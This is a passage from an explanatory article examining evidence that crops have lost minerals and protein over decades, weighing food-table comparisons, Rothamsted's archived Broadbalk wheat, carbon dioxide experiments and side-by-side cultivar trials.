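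Finnish data suggest that this kind of comparison can detect a real change. Finland began adding selenium to fertiliser in 1985. Ekholm and colleagues (2007) compared foods from the mid-1970s and the 2000s and found that only selenium had increased, while potassium, manganese, zinc and copper had declined. Davis notes that they did not report the size of these changes, so the declines are hard to compare with the American and British ones.

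### Chinese cereals from 1980 to 2024

The Chinese study of rice, wheat and maize that found almost no net change in wheat protein used different kinds of sources from these comparisons. Bai and colleagues took yields from the national statistical yearbook and nutrient values from a search of the scientific literature. The search returned 16,459 records, of which 326 met their criteria. They required each study to report the harvest year and averaged repeated measurements of the same cultivar in the same year.

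This approach avoids one weakness of food tables, because every value has a known harvest date. However, the cultivars, regions and laboratories differ from year to year, depending on what researchers happened to publish. The year of harvest accounts for 1.8% of the variation in rice protein and 10.3% in maize protein. The line fitted to the rice samples slopes downwards, yet average rice protein was 7.4 grams per 100 grams in 1980–1984, peaked at 10.1 in 2005–2009 and was still 8.5 in 2020–2024.

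Bai and colleagues also report that protein was lower when yields were higher. They had no yield data for individual samples, so they assigned each one the national average yield for its harvest year. Average yields rose through most of the period, so this analysis mostly repeats the comparison over time. It cannot show that higher-yielding cultivars or fields had less protein.

Bai and colleagues report that dietary fibre in wheat rose from 2.8 grams per 100 grams in 1985–1989 to 12.7 in 2020–2024, and they treat this as a change in the grain. The rise more likely reflects a change in laboratory method, which can distort other comparisons across decades too. Older analyses measured "crude" fibre, which leaves out much of what laboratories now count as dietary fibre. Davis and colleagues excluded fibre from their American study because the USDA had switched from measuring crude fibre to measuring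 dietary fibre.

### Errors in the old measurements

In *Mineral nutrient composition of vegetables, fruits and grains* (2017), Robin Marles, then at Canada's Bureau of Nutritional Sciences, made the most detailed case against comparing tables, calling the method "inherently a flawed approach" for four main reasons.

The first concerns sampling. A table describes the food on sale at one time, and later samples may come from other regions or seasons, or from riper produce. The effect can be large. The USDA's 1999 data gave 26 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams for summer and early autumn tomatoes but 10 for winter and spring tomatoes, though each figure came from a single sample.

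Laboratory methods have changed too. Chemists in the 1920s and 1930s measured iron in plants by titration or by the depth of a colour reaction. Official methods using atomic absorption, which identifies elements by the light they absorb, arrived in the 1970s. A method that measures the light emitted by hot, ionised samples followed in the 1980s. Some table entries also come from journal articles with their own methods.

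Marles's other two points are that the cultivars on sale have changed and that mineral levels vary greatly even within one crop at one time. In winter wheat trials that Marles cites, iron, zinc and copper varied threefold between samples and manganese fivefold. Among the American garden crops, the typical spread of iron values for a single food was 53% of the average. Two tables could therefore differ by 15% for one food without any change in the crop, though such random variation should largely cancel out over many foods.

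Changes in cultivars differ from the other problems because they can change the food itself. If people now buy lower-mineral cultivars, breeding may be the reason, but the tables do not separate this change from the rest.

Soil on the samples is a more troublesome source of error for iron. According to Davis and colleagues, soil contains around 10,000 times as much iron as plants do. At that ratio, 10 milligrams of soil left on a 100-gram sample would double the iron reading. Less than 2 milligrams would raise it by 18%, enough to account for the 15% decline in the American tables if later laboratories removed all the soil. Equipment can also contaminate samples. Older measurements of chromium in food were often several times too high because stainless steel equipment added chromium to the samples.

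Systematic errors might explain any single decline, but Davis finds it "scarcely credible" that separate errors, all working in the same direction, explain every significant one. As an illustration, if each of the 33 medians had fallen above or below 1 by coin toss, 25 or more would have fallen below it only about once in 440 tries.

The weakness in this argument is that the errors may not be independent. Better washing, cleaner equipment and purer chemicals would each lower the readings for several minerals at once. Davis and colleagues noted in 2004 that improved methods tend to give lower results, especially for minerals. In the coin-toss comparison, one change in laboratory practice could decide many of the tosses together. The data sets also overlap, which makes the 33 results even less independent.

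Other errors make the decline look smaller than it was, which supports Davis. The 1999 figures for vitamin C include an oxidised form that the 1950 figures mostly leave out, so the real fall was probably nearer 20% than 15%. Cleaner vegetables would not explain a decline in riboflavin, although changes in how chemists extract and identify vitamins might.

The nutrients measured most dependably provide another test of the reply. Davis and colleagues suggest that these are protein and ash, because both are major components and the methods for measuring them have probably changed least. Each fell by only 6% at the median. The fall in ash was not significant, and the fall in protein was significant for the median but not for the geometric mean. The tables therefore give some support for a small decline, but much weaker support for the losses of a third or a half that appear for some nutrients.

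### The "Hollow Harvests" report

Deep Science Ventures, a British firm that sets up new companies, published the report *Hollow Harvests* in autumn 2026. The report claims that cereals, bread, apples, carrots, peas and other common foods have lost 20% to 50% of several key nutrients over six decades, as reported by Vasilopoulos (2026) in *Study Finds Sharp Decline in Nutrients in Fruits, Vegetables and Grains*.

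Press accounts describe the report as a review of earlier evidence with some new modelling, and mention no new measurements of food. Neto (2026), in *Frutas e legumes já não têm os mesmos nutrientes*, says that the report gathers existing evidence of lower mineral concentrations. Watson (2026), in *Could GLP-1 drugs finally put a price on crop nutrient density?*, says that it models a future in which 15% of British adults take appetite-reducing weight-loss drugs and nutrient density falls by another 15%. About 5 million working-age adults could then get too little selenium, potassium and iron. Because this estimate assumes a further decline, it is not evidence that one has occurred.

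A range of 20% to 50% fits the nutrients with the largest recorded losses better than the typical nutrient. Of the 13 nutrients in the American study, only riboflavin, and perhaps vitamin C once its figure is corrected, had a median decline of more than 20%. In the British tables, iron, copper and sodium fell by about half, but potassium, calcium and phosphorus fell by less than 5% or not at all.

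The accounts also differ on the cause. Vasilopoulos writes that the report attributes much of the decline to soil degradation, while Morrison (2026), in *Are crops really losing their nutrients*, emphasises breeding for yield. Watson lists both, along with dilution from fertiliser. Deep Science Ventures has a commercial interest in the subject, since it lists a soil-health business among the companies it has built. Its recommendation to update food composition data would be useful whichever explanation is right.

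A few weeks earlier, the BBC programme *More or Less* had asked Marles, by then retired, whether carrots were becoming less nutritious. Guarino (2026), in *Where have all the nutrients gone?*, reports that the answer "hasn't really changed much" since the earlier review. A simple yes or no would mislead, because the American figures for carrots, corrected for water, changed in both directions between 1950 and 1999. Iron fell by about 40% and calcium by 33%, while phosphorus rose by 15% and vitamin A more than doubled.

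Some versions of the claim go well beyond what these studies found. Britain's Quadram Institute, a food research centre, has rejected reports that tomatoes have lost 90% of their nutrients. In the USDA tables, tomatoes' largest loss was in calcium, which fell by a little over half.

### Whether breeding caused the decline

Davis and colleagues concluded that changes in cultivars were the easiest explanation for any real declines. They argued that farmers routinely add nitrogen and phosphorus to modern soils, yet the tables show declines in phosphorus and in protein, which plants build from nitrogen. This is evidence against the idea that soils have run short of these nutrients, but not against environmental dilution, which Davis and colleagues accept probably contributed.

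Their second argument relies on the ratios above 1. They reason that a cause affecting all crops, such as soil depletion, should not have left so many foods with higher concentrations. But breeding for yield should also have affected most crops, since yields rose for all 24 American vegetables that Davis examined. Davis and colleagues answer that cultivars vary so much that some will gain nutrients by chance, despite the trend. Someone who blamed soil or laboratory methods could give the same answer, so the mixed results do not favour one explanation over another.

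USDA food tables show a large fall in broccoli's calcium but not its cause. The figure went from 12.9 milligrams per gram of dry matter in 1950 to 9.4 in 1963, 5.2 in 1982 and 4.4 in 2003. Marathon, a high-yielding, low-calcium hybrid that dominated American production from the early 1990s, can't explain most of the fall, because about 90% of it had appeared in the tables by 1982 and breeders didn't release Marathon until 1985. Earlier cultivars may have been responsible, but the entries name only the vegetable. The part of the plant that chemists analysed may also have changed, since the 1950 entry was for "flower stalks" and the 1999 one for "broccoli".

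Mayer and colleagues believe that the declines are real and important, but they call the evidence for genetic dilution in fruit and vegetables "much less clear cut" than in cereals. Food tables can suggest that nutrient concentrations have fallen, but determining how much of the fall, if any, is due to breeding requires side-by-side trials.

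## Archived wheat from Rothamsted, and the soil and carbon dioxide explanations

Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute north of London, has grown wheat on a field called Broadbalk since 1843 and has kept dried grain from every harvest. One laboratory can therefore measure the minerals in Victorian and modern wheat with the same equipment, which is impossible for old foods recorded only in tables.

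### The Broadbalk experiment

Lawes and Gilbert started the experiment to test how inorganic fertilisers and manure affect wheat yields, according to Rothamsted Research. They divided the field into parallel plots and gave each a different treatment. One plot has had no fertiliser or manure since the experiment began, while another gets 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare each year. Rothamsted has changed the cultivar more often than the treatments. It had grown 16 cultivars by 2005, and each was among the most common in England when Rothamsted grew it.

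After each harvest, staff dry samples of grain and straw in an oven and seal them in containers. The archive also holds soil samples from various years (Rothamsted Research, 2024).

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain*, analysed 362 grain samples harvested from eight plots between 1845 and 2005. They rinsed, dried and ground each sample, dissolved it in acid and measured its minerals by light emission. Every batch included reference materials of certified composition.

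Most of the doubts about food tables do not apply to this design. The method was the same for every sample, drying removed differences in water content, and the plot, year and cultivar are on record. Fan and colleagues also compared their steel mill with hand grinding in a stone mortar and found no sign that the mill contaminated the grain. Long storage matters less for minerals than for vitamins, because zinc and iron do not break down with age.

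### Grain minerals before and after 1968

Zinc, iron, copper and magnesium showed no significant trend in most plots between 1845 and 1967. Copper fell slightly in the unfertilised plot, and copper and iron rose in the manured one.

In 1968 Rothamsted replaced the tall cultivar Squarehead's Master with Cappelle Desprez, which has shorter straw. Average yields on the manured plot and on a well-fertilised one then doubled to about 5 tonnes per hectare, according to Rothamsted Research (2006). By 2000–2005, however, the concentration of zinc was 33% to 49% below its average for the tall cultivars, depending on the plot. Copper was lower by 25% to 39% and magnesium by 20% to 27%. Phosphorus, manganese and sulphur declined in much the same way, but calcium fell significantly in only three of the eight plots.

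After 1968, iron concentrations were 23% to 27% lower than before but showed no significant trend, so they seem to have dropped when the short-straw cultivars arrived and then stayed low. Zinc, copper and magnesium continued to fall until 2005. A single switch to short straw would not explain that continued decline, but Rothamsted grew five short-straw cultivars over the period, and the later ones may have had lower concentrations than the earlier ones.

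The remaining zinc may also have become harder to absorb. Grain contains phytate, a phosphorus compound that hinders zinc and iron absorption in the gut, and the ratio of each metal to phytate fell over the 160 years.

The timing suggests that the new cultivars were the cause but does not prove it, because Rothamsted changed other things too. Its dataset *Broadbalk mean long-term winter wheat yields 1852-2016* (2017) lists better control of pests, diseases and weeds, especially since the 1960s.

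### Falling minerals without a rise in yield

The unfertilised plot is the most informative because its grain minerals fell too, even though its yield stayed at around 1 tonne per hectare with both tall and short-straw wheat. Zinc in its grain fell by 0.38 mg/kg per year between 1968 and 2005. Fan and colleagues compared it with fertilised and manured plots, where yields had jumped and zinc fell by 0.29 and 0.26 mg/kg per year respectively.

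Dilution by a bigger harvest cannot explain the lower zinc concentration, because the weight of grain stayed the same. Each harvest therefore contained less zinc in total. Fertiliser cannot explain the decline either, because the plot received none.

Short-straw wheat has a much higher harvest index, which is the share of the plant's above-ground mass that is harvested as grain, so it produces less straw for the same grain yield. If an old cultivar makes 1 tonne of grain and 2 tonnes of straw, and a new one makes 1 tonne of each, the harvest index rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If both cultivars take up the same amount of zinc per tonne of above-ground mass and move the same share of it into the grain, the new grain contains a third less zinc.

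Short-straw wheat sends much more of its carbohydrate to the grain, and Fan and colleagues similarly propose that the movement of minerals out of the leaves and stems does not increase enough to match. They think it unlikely that the dwarfing genes also reduce the uptake of several different minerals from the soil. They inferred this from grain concentrations and did not trace minerals through the plant.

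So a cultivar bred for yield can have a lower mineral concentration than its predecessor, even in a field where it yields no more. Breeders changed how the plant divides its growth, and it grows that way on poor soil too.

### Separating yield from harvest index

To estimate how much each factor mattered, Fan and colleagues fitted this equation to the samples from all years and plots, leaving out one plot for magnesium:

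concentration = constant + a × yield + b × harvest index

| Mineral | Change per extra tonne per hectare (mg/kg) | Change per 0.1 rise in harvest index (mg/kg) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | −1.13 | −1.79 | 56% |
| Iron | −0.08 (not significant) | −2.24 | 33% |
| Copper | −0.23 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Magnesium | −14.3 | −50.4 | 47% |

A rise in yield from 2.5 to 5 tonnes per hectare is therefore associated with a fall of about 2.8 mg/kg in zinc concentration. A rise of 0.2 in harvest index, a figure chosen here for illustration, is associated with a further fall of 3.6 mg/kg. For iron, only harvest index had a significant effect.

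These coefficients are not very secure, because yield and harvest index tend to rise together (correlation 0.64) and both went up after 1968 along with much else. The harvest index figures are also too high, because the harvesters cut the crop 10 to 15 cm above the ground and left some straw behind. The error is probably larger for short-straw wheat, since the stubble is a bigger part of a short stem.

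The equation also fits the unfertilised plot poorly. Zinc there fell by 0.38 mg/kg per year, or about 14 mg/kg over 37 years. Yield barely changed, so the equation could account for that loss only if harvest index had risen by nearly 0.8, which is not realistic. Harvest index may have a stronger effect on unfertilised soil than on average. The later cultivars may also have taken up less zinc, as researchers suspected of newer Indian rice, but the equation has no term for this.

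### Old and new wheat in the same seasons

A trial on the same field gives better evidence that genes were responsible. From 1988 to 1990, researchers grew Squarehead's Master alongside Brimstone, a modern short-straw cultivar, in the unfertilised plot and several fertilised ones. The table compares the results with the difference between all archived tall and short-straw samples.

| Mineral | Squarehead's Master (mg/kg) | Brimstone (mg/kg) | Difference | Difference between all tall and all short-straw samples |
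|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 27.3 | 19.5 | −29% | −27% |
| Iron | 41.3 | 32.6 | −21% | −22% |
| Copper | 4.5 | 3.4 | −24% | −28% |
| Magnesium | 1,099 | 831 | −24% | −19% |

Fan and colleagues report differences of 18% to 29%, although their published averages give 21% to 29%. Either way, two cultivars grown in the same soil, weather and air differed by about as much as wheat from before and after 1968.

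The trial also addresses possible dust contamination in the archive, because the gap in iron was just as large when both cultivars came from the same harvests. The older grain might have picked up more dust, which is rich in iron, because of how it was harvested. *Assessing the evolution of wheat grain traits during the last 166 years* (Ben Mariem, Gámez and colleagues, 2020) describes how workers used to cut the crop with scythes and cart the sheaves to barns for threshing, whereas a small combine harvester is now used.

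Squarehead's Master had 18% less zinc in this trial than the average for the archived tall wheat. Brimstone had 20% less than the average for short-straw wheat, even though most of that wheat grew within 20 years of the trial. The choice of plots and seasons probably lowered the zinc measured in both varieties, so the result for Squarehead's Master does not necessarily mean that growing conditions had become worse for zinc.

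A genetic difference of this size accounts for most of the drop between the two eras but only part of the later decline in zinc, since the loss had reached 33% to 49% by 2000–2005.

### Soil depletion

Total concentrations of the minerals that Fan and colleagues measured in Broadbalk soil samples either held steady or rose, and zinc increased by 40% to 60% after 1860. For these minerals, the results contradict the popular explanation that levels in crops fell because intensive farming exhausted the soil. Manure and fertiliser supplied some of the additional minerals, and the unfertilised plot gained zinc from the air.

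Plants can use only part of the minerals in soil, so total concentrations can mislead. Fan and colleagues therefore treated soil from one fertilised plot with mild chemicals that extract the more available fraction, and found that available zinc, copper and magnesium had all increased substantially. Because they tested only one plot, the evidence about availability is more limited than the evidence about totals.

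Manure contains a good deal of zinc, and it kept grain zinc about 5 mg/kg higher in the manured plot than in a fertilised plot, both before and after 1968, but it did not prevent the decline. Average grain zinc fell from 37.2 mg/kg before 1968 to 27.4 afterwards in the manured plot, and from 32.2 to 21.9 in the fertilised plot.

Excess phosphorus in the soil is another possible explanation for the fall in zinc. *Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars fall short*, a 2026 analysis, cites earlier work in which wheat had less zinc where the soil had more available phosphorus, partly because phosphorus reduces zinc uptake. On Broadbalk, phosphorus had built up so much by 2001 that Rothamsted stopped applying it to several plots. But zinc also fell in wheat from the unfertilised plot, which had never been given phosphorus.

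Broadbalk shows that grain can lose minerals even when the soil has not, but soil can still matter elsewhere. According to the same 2026 analysis, grain contained more zinc where the soil did, and grain from zinc-deficient soils may contain less zinc than people need.

Farmers now use far more nitrogen fertiliser, which raises yields, so its effect on grain minerals needs a separate check. *The effects of increasing yields on the macro‐ and microelement concentrations* (McGrath, 1985) examined a UK survey of winter wheat and three experiments. According to Fan and colleagues, it showed that grain minerals did not fall when nitrogen raised the yield of the same cultivars. Mineral uptake must have kept pace with growth, unlike in the fertilised raspberry plants. The 2026 analysis also found that grain zinc improved more on soils with more nitrogen. McGrath's result makes nitrogen an unlikely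 cause of the decline at Broadbalk, but it does not rule out harm from other ways of raising yield.

### Carbon dioxide

Wheat, rice and most other plants use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which speeds up when the air contains more carbon dioxide. The plants then make more carbohydrate, which can dilute the other contents of the grain. They also partly close the pores in their leaves and lose less water, so less water carries minerals from the soil into the plant. Maize and sorghum use a different form, C4, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf, so extra carbon dioxide in the air affects them less.

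Ben Mariem and colleagues argue that carbon dioxide, warming and short straw all contributed to the changes in wheat. They analysed grain from Broadbalk's manured plot and from herbarium specimens collected in 16 countries, covering 1850 to 2016. Protein fell by 26% at Broadbalk. In the worldwide samples it averaged 17.0% before 1955 and 13.1% from 1965 onwards. Zinc and magnesium in the Broadbalk grain fell as carbon dioxide rose, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.85.

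Those correlations cannot separate the effects of carbon dioxide and breeding, because carbon dioxide levels rose fastest in the same decades that Rothamsted grew short-straw wheat. Ben Mariem and colleagues averaged the samples for each year without accounting for cultivar. In the worldwide samples, the older grain came from places such as Algeria, Iraq and Yemen, and much of the newer grain came from China, Australia and Europe. Any of these differences could affect protein.

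Free-air enrichment experiments give a more direct answer. Researchers release carbon dioxide over rings of crops in an open field and grow the same cultivars nearby in ordinary air. *Increasing CO2 threatens human nutrition* (Myers, Zanobetti and colleagues, 2014) combined 143 such comparisons from Japan, Australia and the United States. Wheat grown at about 548 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, rather than about 382, had 9.3% less zinc (95% confidence interval 5.9% to 12.7%), 5.1% less iron (3.7% to 6.5%) and 6.3% less protein (5.2% to 7.5%).

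Larger datasets also show nutrients declining as carbon dioxide rises. Loladze (2014), in *Hidden shift of the ionome of plants exposed to elevated CO2*, pooled 7,761 observations on C3 plants, including leaves as well as edible parts, and found that minerals declined by 8% overall and by 6.1% in open-field studies. Ter Haar, van Bodegom and Scherer (2025), in *CO2 Rise Directly Impairs Crop Nutritional Quality*, gathered results for the edible parts of 43 crops and adjusted them all to a rise from 350 to 550 ppm. Nutrients fell by 3.2% on average, and zinc in C3 plants fell by 7.1%. A 2026 review, *Elevated CO2 and the hidden hunger crisis*, reports that zinc in wheat fell by around 9% to 12% in open-field experiments.

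Carbohydrate dilution is probably only part of the cause. Dilution by extra starch alone should lower all minerals in a crop by a similar percentage, but Myers and colleagues found that the changes differed between minerals. In rice, zinc fell by a significantly different amount from copper and calcium, and boron rose.

Although carbon dioxide rose smoothly, it could have produced something like a 1960s break in zinc. It rose by 31 ppm in the 115 years before 1965 and by 82 ppm in the next 51 years, about six times as fast. A mineral that responded to it would barely change at first and then fall more noticeably, much as zinc did. Carbon dioxide is a less plausible explanation for iron, which dropped and then levelled off.

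The size of the decline is a bigger problem for this explanation. Between 1965 and the early 2000s, carbon dioxide rose by about 60 ppm. If zinc falls in proportion to that rise, the estimates above imply that wheat lost 2% to 4% of its zinc, compared with the 33% to 49% recorded at Broadbalk. Ter Haar and colleagues cite evidence that the response is roughly proportional over the range they studied, but few experiments have tested carbon dioxide levels below today's, and plants may respond more strongly at those levels. To explain even a 33% loss, the response would need to be about eight times as steep as the highest estimate. Carbon dioxide also cannot explain the difference between Squarehead's Master and Brimstone, which grew in the same air.

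Field records do not always show the expected effect either. Bai and colleagues cite Bloom and Plant's analysis of Californian wheat trials from 1985 to 2019, when carbon dioxide rose by 19%. After adjusting for farming practice and environment, Bloom and Plant found no change in protein concentration. Carbon dioxide probably contributed a little to the losses at Broadbalk. It matters more for the future, because the enrichment experiments simulate levels that the air may reach around mid-century.

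### One field and a few cultivars

Broadbalk is a single site, and for most of its history it grew one cultivar at a time. The experiment began before modern statistics, so its treatments were not replicated, and Fan and colleagues had to treat different years as replicates. The direct comparison involved only two cultivars, Brimstone and Squarehead's Master. Brimstone might have had unusually low minerals for a modern wheat, though the gap between the two cultivars is close to the average gap between the two groups. A firmer estimate of breeding's effect requires trials of many cultivars grown together.

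The measurements are also of whole grain, but most people eat white flour. Milling removes the outer layers, which hold much of the grain's minerals, so a loss in the grain need not cause an equal loss in bread.

Even if every cereal had lost 27% of its zinc, the effect on a mixed diet would be limited. A British survey from 2000–01, which Fan and colleagues cite, found that cereal products supplied 25% of adults' zinc. Assuming that loss, and that milling removed the same share of zinc as before, the same diet made with the older grain would have contained about 9% more zinc. The effect would be larger for people who get most of their zinc from wheat.

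## Old and new cultivars grown side by side

A side-by-side trial grows old and new cultivars in the same field in the same season, so any consistent difference in their grain must come from their genes or from how those genes respond to that field.

The environment can greatly affect the mineral content of grain. *Grain Mineral Accumulation Changes in Chinese Maize Cultivars Released in Different Decades* reports that 24 cultivars averaged 29.1 mg/kg of zinc in 2010 and 20.6 in 2011, at the same site and with the same fertiliser. That 29% drop is larger than the decline the trial found between the oldest and newest cultivars. Someone comparing old cultivars grown in 2010 with new ones grown in 2011 would therefore have mistaken an effect of the season for an effect of breeding.

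Researchers usually sow each cultivar in several small plots placed at random, so that a patch of good soil doesn't favour cultivars from one era. They then compare the average nutrient concentrations of old and new cultivars, or fit a line to concentration against year of release. The slope of that line estimates the genetic change per year.

Side-by-side trials have two weaknesses. The results can depend on the growing conditions researchers choose, because heavy fertiliser or a modern strain of rust may affect a cultivar from 1930 differently from one bred to cope with them. Researchers can also test only cultivars whose seed has survived, and they tend to pick the popular ones.

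### Sixty-three traits in Central European wheat

Many trials measure only a few nutrients already suspected of declining. El Hassouni, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Historic insights and future potential in wheat*, measured 63 traits, so their results can show what breeding improved as well as what it made worse. They grew 282 bread wheats, released between 1961 and 2021, at sites across Germany in 2020 and 2021. To save money, they measured minerals in only 200 of them.

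| Trait | Change in newer cultivars | Did breeders select for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grain yield | Up from 8.1 to almost 10 tonnes per hectare | Yes |
| Resistance to fungal diseases such as powdery mildew | Better | Yes |
| Lodging | Less, because plants are shorter | Yes |
| Loaf volume and protein quality | Up until about 1990, then level or slightly down | Yes |
| Protein and wet gluten | Down, but less than the rise in yield would suggest | Yes, to limit the fall |
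| Almost all minerals | Slightly down | No |

Yield rose by nearly a quarter, the only one of these changes that El Hassouni and colleagues quantify in their text. They expected the decline in minerals because several were negatively correlated with yield and European breeders had not selected for or against any mineral.

Protein fell much less than its strong negative correlation with yield (−0.78) would suggest. Germany assigns each wheat to one of four quality classes (E, A, B and C, from best to worst) using minimum standards for seven quality traits, so breeders had a reason to keep protein up while they raised yield. Changes in baking quality also depended on what breeders needed from the crop. Baking quality rose until about 1990 and then held steady among cultivars in the top two classes, but stayed level or declined in the bottom two.

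Selection for protein may also have kept minerals, which breeders ignored, from falling further. Most minerals rose and fell with protein across the cultivars, with sulphur showing the strongest correlation (0.73), and E-class wheats tended to contain more minerals than C-class ones.

High-yielding cultivars were not always low in minerals. Patras, a cultivar widely grown in Germany, yielded 9.8 tonnes per hectare and ranked in the upper half for both iron and zinc. This combination was already on the market, so breeders did not have to look for it in a wild relative of wheat.

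The trends are less certain for the early decades, because most of the cultivars date from after 2000 and the older ones were market leaders whose seed was still available. Average site yields also ranged from 7.3 to 10.7 tonnes per hectare under similar farming practice, a wider gap than between the oldest and newest cultivars.

### American winter wheats

Garvin, Welch and Finley (2006), in *Historical shifts in the seed mineral micronutrient concentration*, grew 14 hard red winter wheats from more than a century of American production at two locations in Kansas. Zinc was lower in newer and higher-yielding cultivars at both locations, but iron followed that pattern at only one. Selenium also declined with release date at only one location. The cultivars were the same at both locations, so the size of a genetic loss, or whether a trial detects one at all, depends partly on where the cultivars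 are grown.

In a later Nebraska experiment, Motta-Romero, Niyongira and colleagues (2021, *Effects of foliar fungicide on yield, micronutrients, and cadmium in grains*) grew 18 cultivars released between 1933 and 2013, with and without a fungicide spray. They reported annual rates of change, which can be multiplied by 80 to get the change over the whole period.

| Measure | Without fungicide | With fungicide |
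|---|---|---|
| Yield | +1.0 tonnes per hectare | +2.1 tonnes per hectare |
| Protein | −1.4 percentage points | −1.5 percentage points |
| Zinc | −4.6 mg/kg | −5.4 mg/kg |
| Iron | −3.5 mg/kg | −2.8 mg/kg |
| Magnesium, manganese, phosphorus | No significant trend | No significant trend |

The newer cultivars contain roughly 15% to 20% less zinc than the older ones. Their levels of phytate, which hinders zinc absorption, are about the same, so the zinc that remains is probably also harder to absorb.

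In side-by-side trials, disease can shrink the grain of old, susceptible cultivars and concentrate its minerals, which might make these cultivars look more nutritious than they are. But zinc and iron declined at similar rates with and without disease control, so disease is unlikely to have produced the trend.

Motta-Romero and colleagues then tested how much of each decline higher yield could explain. After they adjusted for yield, newer cultivars no longer had significantly less iron, as dilution predicts. Protein still declined with release year, and so did zinc in the sprayed plots, so something besides higher yield must have lowered those two.

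Spraying with fungicide affected some minerals more than 80 years of breeding did. It reduced average magnesium by 24%, from 1,800 to 1,362 mg/kg, although magnesium had no significant trend across the cultivars. If the plants took up the same amount of magnesium with and without fungicide, yield would have to rise by 32% to dilute it that much. The lowest cultivar average for yield rose by 19% with fungicide and the highest by 31%, so dilution accounts for most of the fall but probably not all of it.

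In the unsprayed plots, cadmium, a toxic metal, rose by about 0.03 mg/kg across 80 years of cultivar releases. Most samples fell between the legal limits in China (0.1 mg/kg) and Europe (0.2 mg/kg). The researchers deliberately chose a site with a lot of cadmium in the soil, probably left over from wartime munitions manufacturing, so these levels do not represent ordinary American wheat. Fungicide lowered cadmium and removed the upward trend.

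Other comparisons found similar results for wheat in general. *Chasing high and stable wheat grain mineral content* found lower grain minerals in modern wheats than in old Swedish cultivars, both with normal watering and under drought. *Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars*, which pools many studies, found declines in all three nutrients among cultivars released since 1960.

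### Low ash and soft white wheat

Breeders of soft white wheat often select for low ash, the mineral residue left when flour is burned. Millers turn this wheat into pale flour for cakes and biscuits, and high ash content darkens the product.

Murphy, Reeves and Jones (2008), in *Relationship between yield and mineral nutrient concentrations*, argue that selecting for low ash, rather than raising yield, lowered the minerals in wheat from the American Pacific Northwest. They grew 63 spring wheats at Pullman, Washington, in 2004 and 2005, with very little fertiliser. Fifty-six were historical cultivars. The other seven were modern and together covered about 69% of Washington's spring wheat area in 2003. The modern wheats averaged 1.9 tonnes per hectare and the historical ones 1.1.

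| Mineral | Historical average (mg/kg) | Modern average (mg/kg) | Change | Change as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selenium | 0.0162 | 0.0108 | −33% | −50% |
| Zinc | 33.9 | 27.2 | −20% | −25% |
| Copper | 4.8 | 4.1 | −15% | −16% |
| Iron | 35.7 | 32.3 | −10% | −11% |
| Phosphorus | 3,797 | 3,493 | −8% | −9% |
| Magnesium | 1,403 | 1,308 | −7% | −7% |
| Manganese | 50.0 | 46.8 | −6% | −7% |
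| Calcium | 422 | 399 | −5% (not significant) | −6% |

The published percentages are too high because Murphy and colleagues divided each difference by the modern average. A decline is normally a share of the starting value, which makes the loss 20% for zinc and 33% for selenium. The published figures, 25% and 50%, are how much more modern wheat a person would have to eat to get the same zinc and selenium, respectively. The modern selenium average is also unstable, as individual cultivars ranged from 0.002 to 0.016 mg/kg.

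Murphy and colleagues then fitted separate trends for soft white and hard red wheat. In soft white wheat, every mineral except calcium and magnesium fell significantly with year of release. In hard red wheat, where breeders in the region do not select strongly for low ash, only zinc fell, and magnesium rose. They concluded that selection for low ash had contributed to the losses and that there is no built-in genetic trade-off between yield and mineral content.

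The comparison is weaker than it looks, for a start because only two of the seven modern cultivars were hard red. The two classes also differed in how much their yields had risen. Averaging the published results for individual cultivars within each class gives these differences between historical and modern wheats:

| Measure | Soft white (32 historical, 5 modern) | Hard red (18 historical, 2 modern) |
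|---|---|---|
| Yield | +86% | +22% |
| Zinc | −22% | −16% |
| Copper | −22% | +4% |
| Iron | −15% | +3% |
| Phosphorus | −10% | −4% |
| Magnesium | −10% | 0 |

Soft white wheat gained far more yield, so genetic dilution would also cause larger losses in that class, and the trial's results fit either explanation.

The averages that Murphy and colleagues published for the 63 cultivars give a correlation of about −0.5 between zinc and yield. This conflicts with the reported correlation of −0.06, which is part of the case against a trade-off. Higher-yielding cultivars had less zinc even among the historical soft white wheats, where the ten highest-yielding averaged 31.2 mg/kg and the ten lowest-yielding averaged 36.4 mg/kg.

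Selection for low ash probably explains some of the mineral loss, especially of phosphorus, but it is unlikely to explain all of the loss of zinc. A kilogram of the historical grain contained about 3,800 mg of phosphorus and 1,400 mg of magnesium, but only about 35 mg each of zinc and iron, so a change in zinc would barely affect an ash test. Breeders who select for low ash therefore select mostly against the more abundant minerals, and this lowers zinc only if zinc tends to fall with them. Yet in soft white wheat, zinc and copper fell by about twice the percentage that phosphorus and magnesium did.

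The loss from low ash, whatever its share of the total, differs from the decline in German wheat because the breeders had ash measurements and lowered ash on purpose.

Soft white wheat seems to have lost an earlier advantage over hard red wheat. At Pullman, historical soft white cultivars averaged 37.3 mg/kg of iron, compared with 33.0 for hard red ones. *Modern wheat classes converge in grain mineral nutrition* (Sever, 2025) describes newer trials across Oregon, Washington and Idaho in which Curtis Adams and colleagues found no overall difference between the classes. In those trials, the nutrients available in the soil mattered more than the cultivar, although some cultivars had more zinc than others in every environment.

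### Maize and broccoli

The Chinese maize trial covers the largest increase in yield. Its cultivars date from 1930 to 2007, and yield roughly quadrupled along the fitted line. Zinc fell by about 17%, nitrogen by 13%, and copper and manganese by about 27% each. Iron, potassium, magnesium and phosphorus did not change significantly.

Zinc concentration fell only 17% while yield quadrupled, so the newest maize put about 3.3 times as much zinc into its grain per hectare as the oldest. The trial may exaggerate the yield gain, because every cultivar received 240 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which probably suited modern hybrids better than maize from the 1930s.

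Fertiliser can also change the size of the genetic difference. In a second experiment, the researchers grew one cultivar from 1989 and one from 1996 at five rates of nitrogen. Heavy nitrogen worsened the losses of copper, iron, potassium and phosphorus in the newer cultivar but not in the older one. A trial with little fertiliser might therefore have found a smaller difference between the cultivars.

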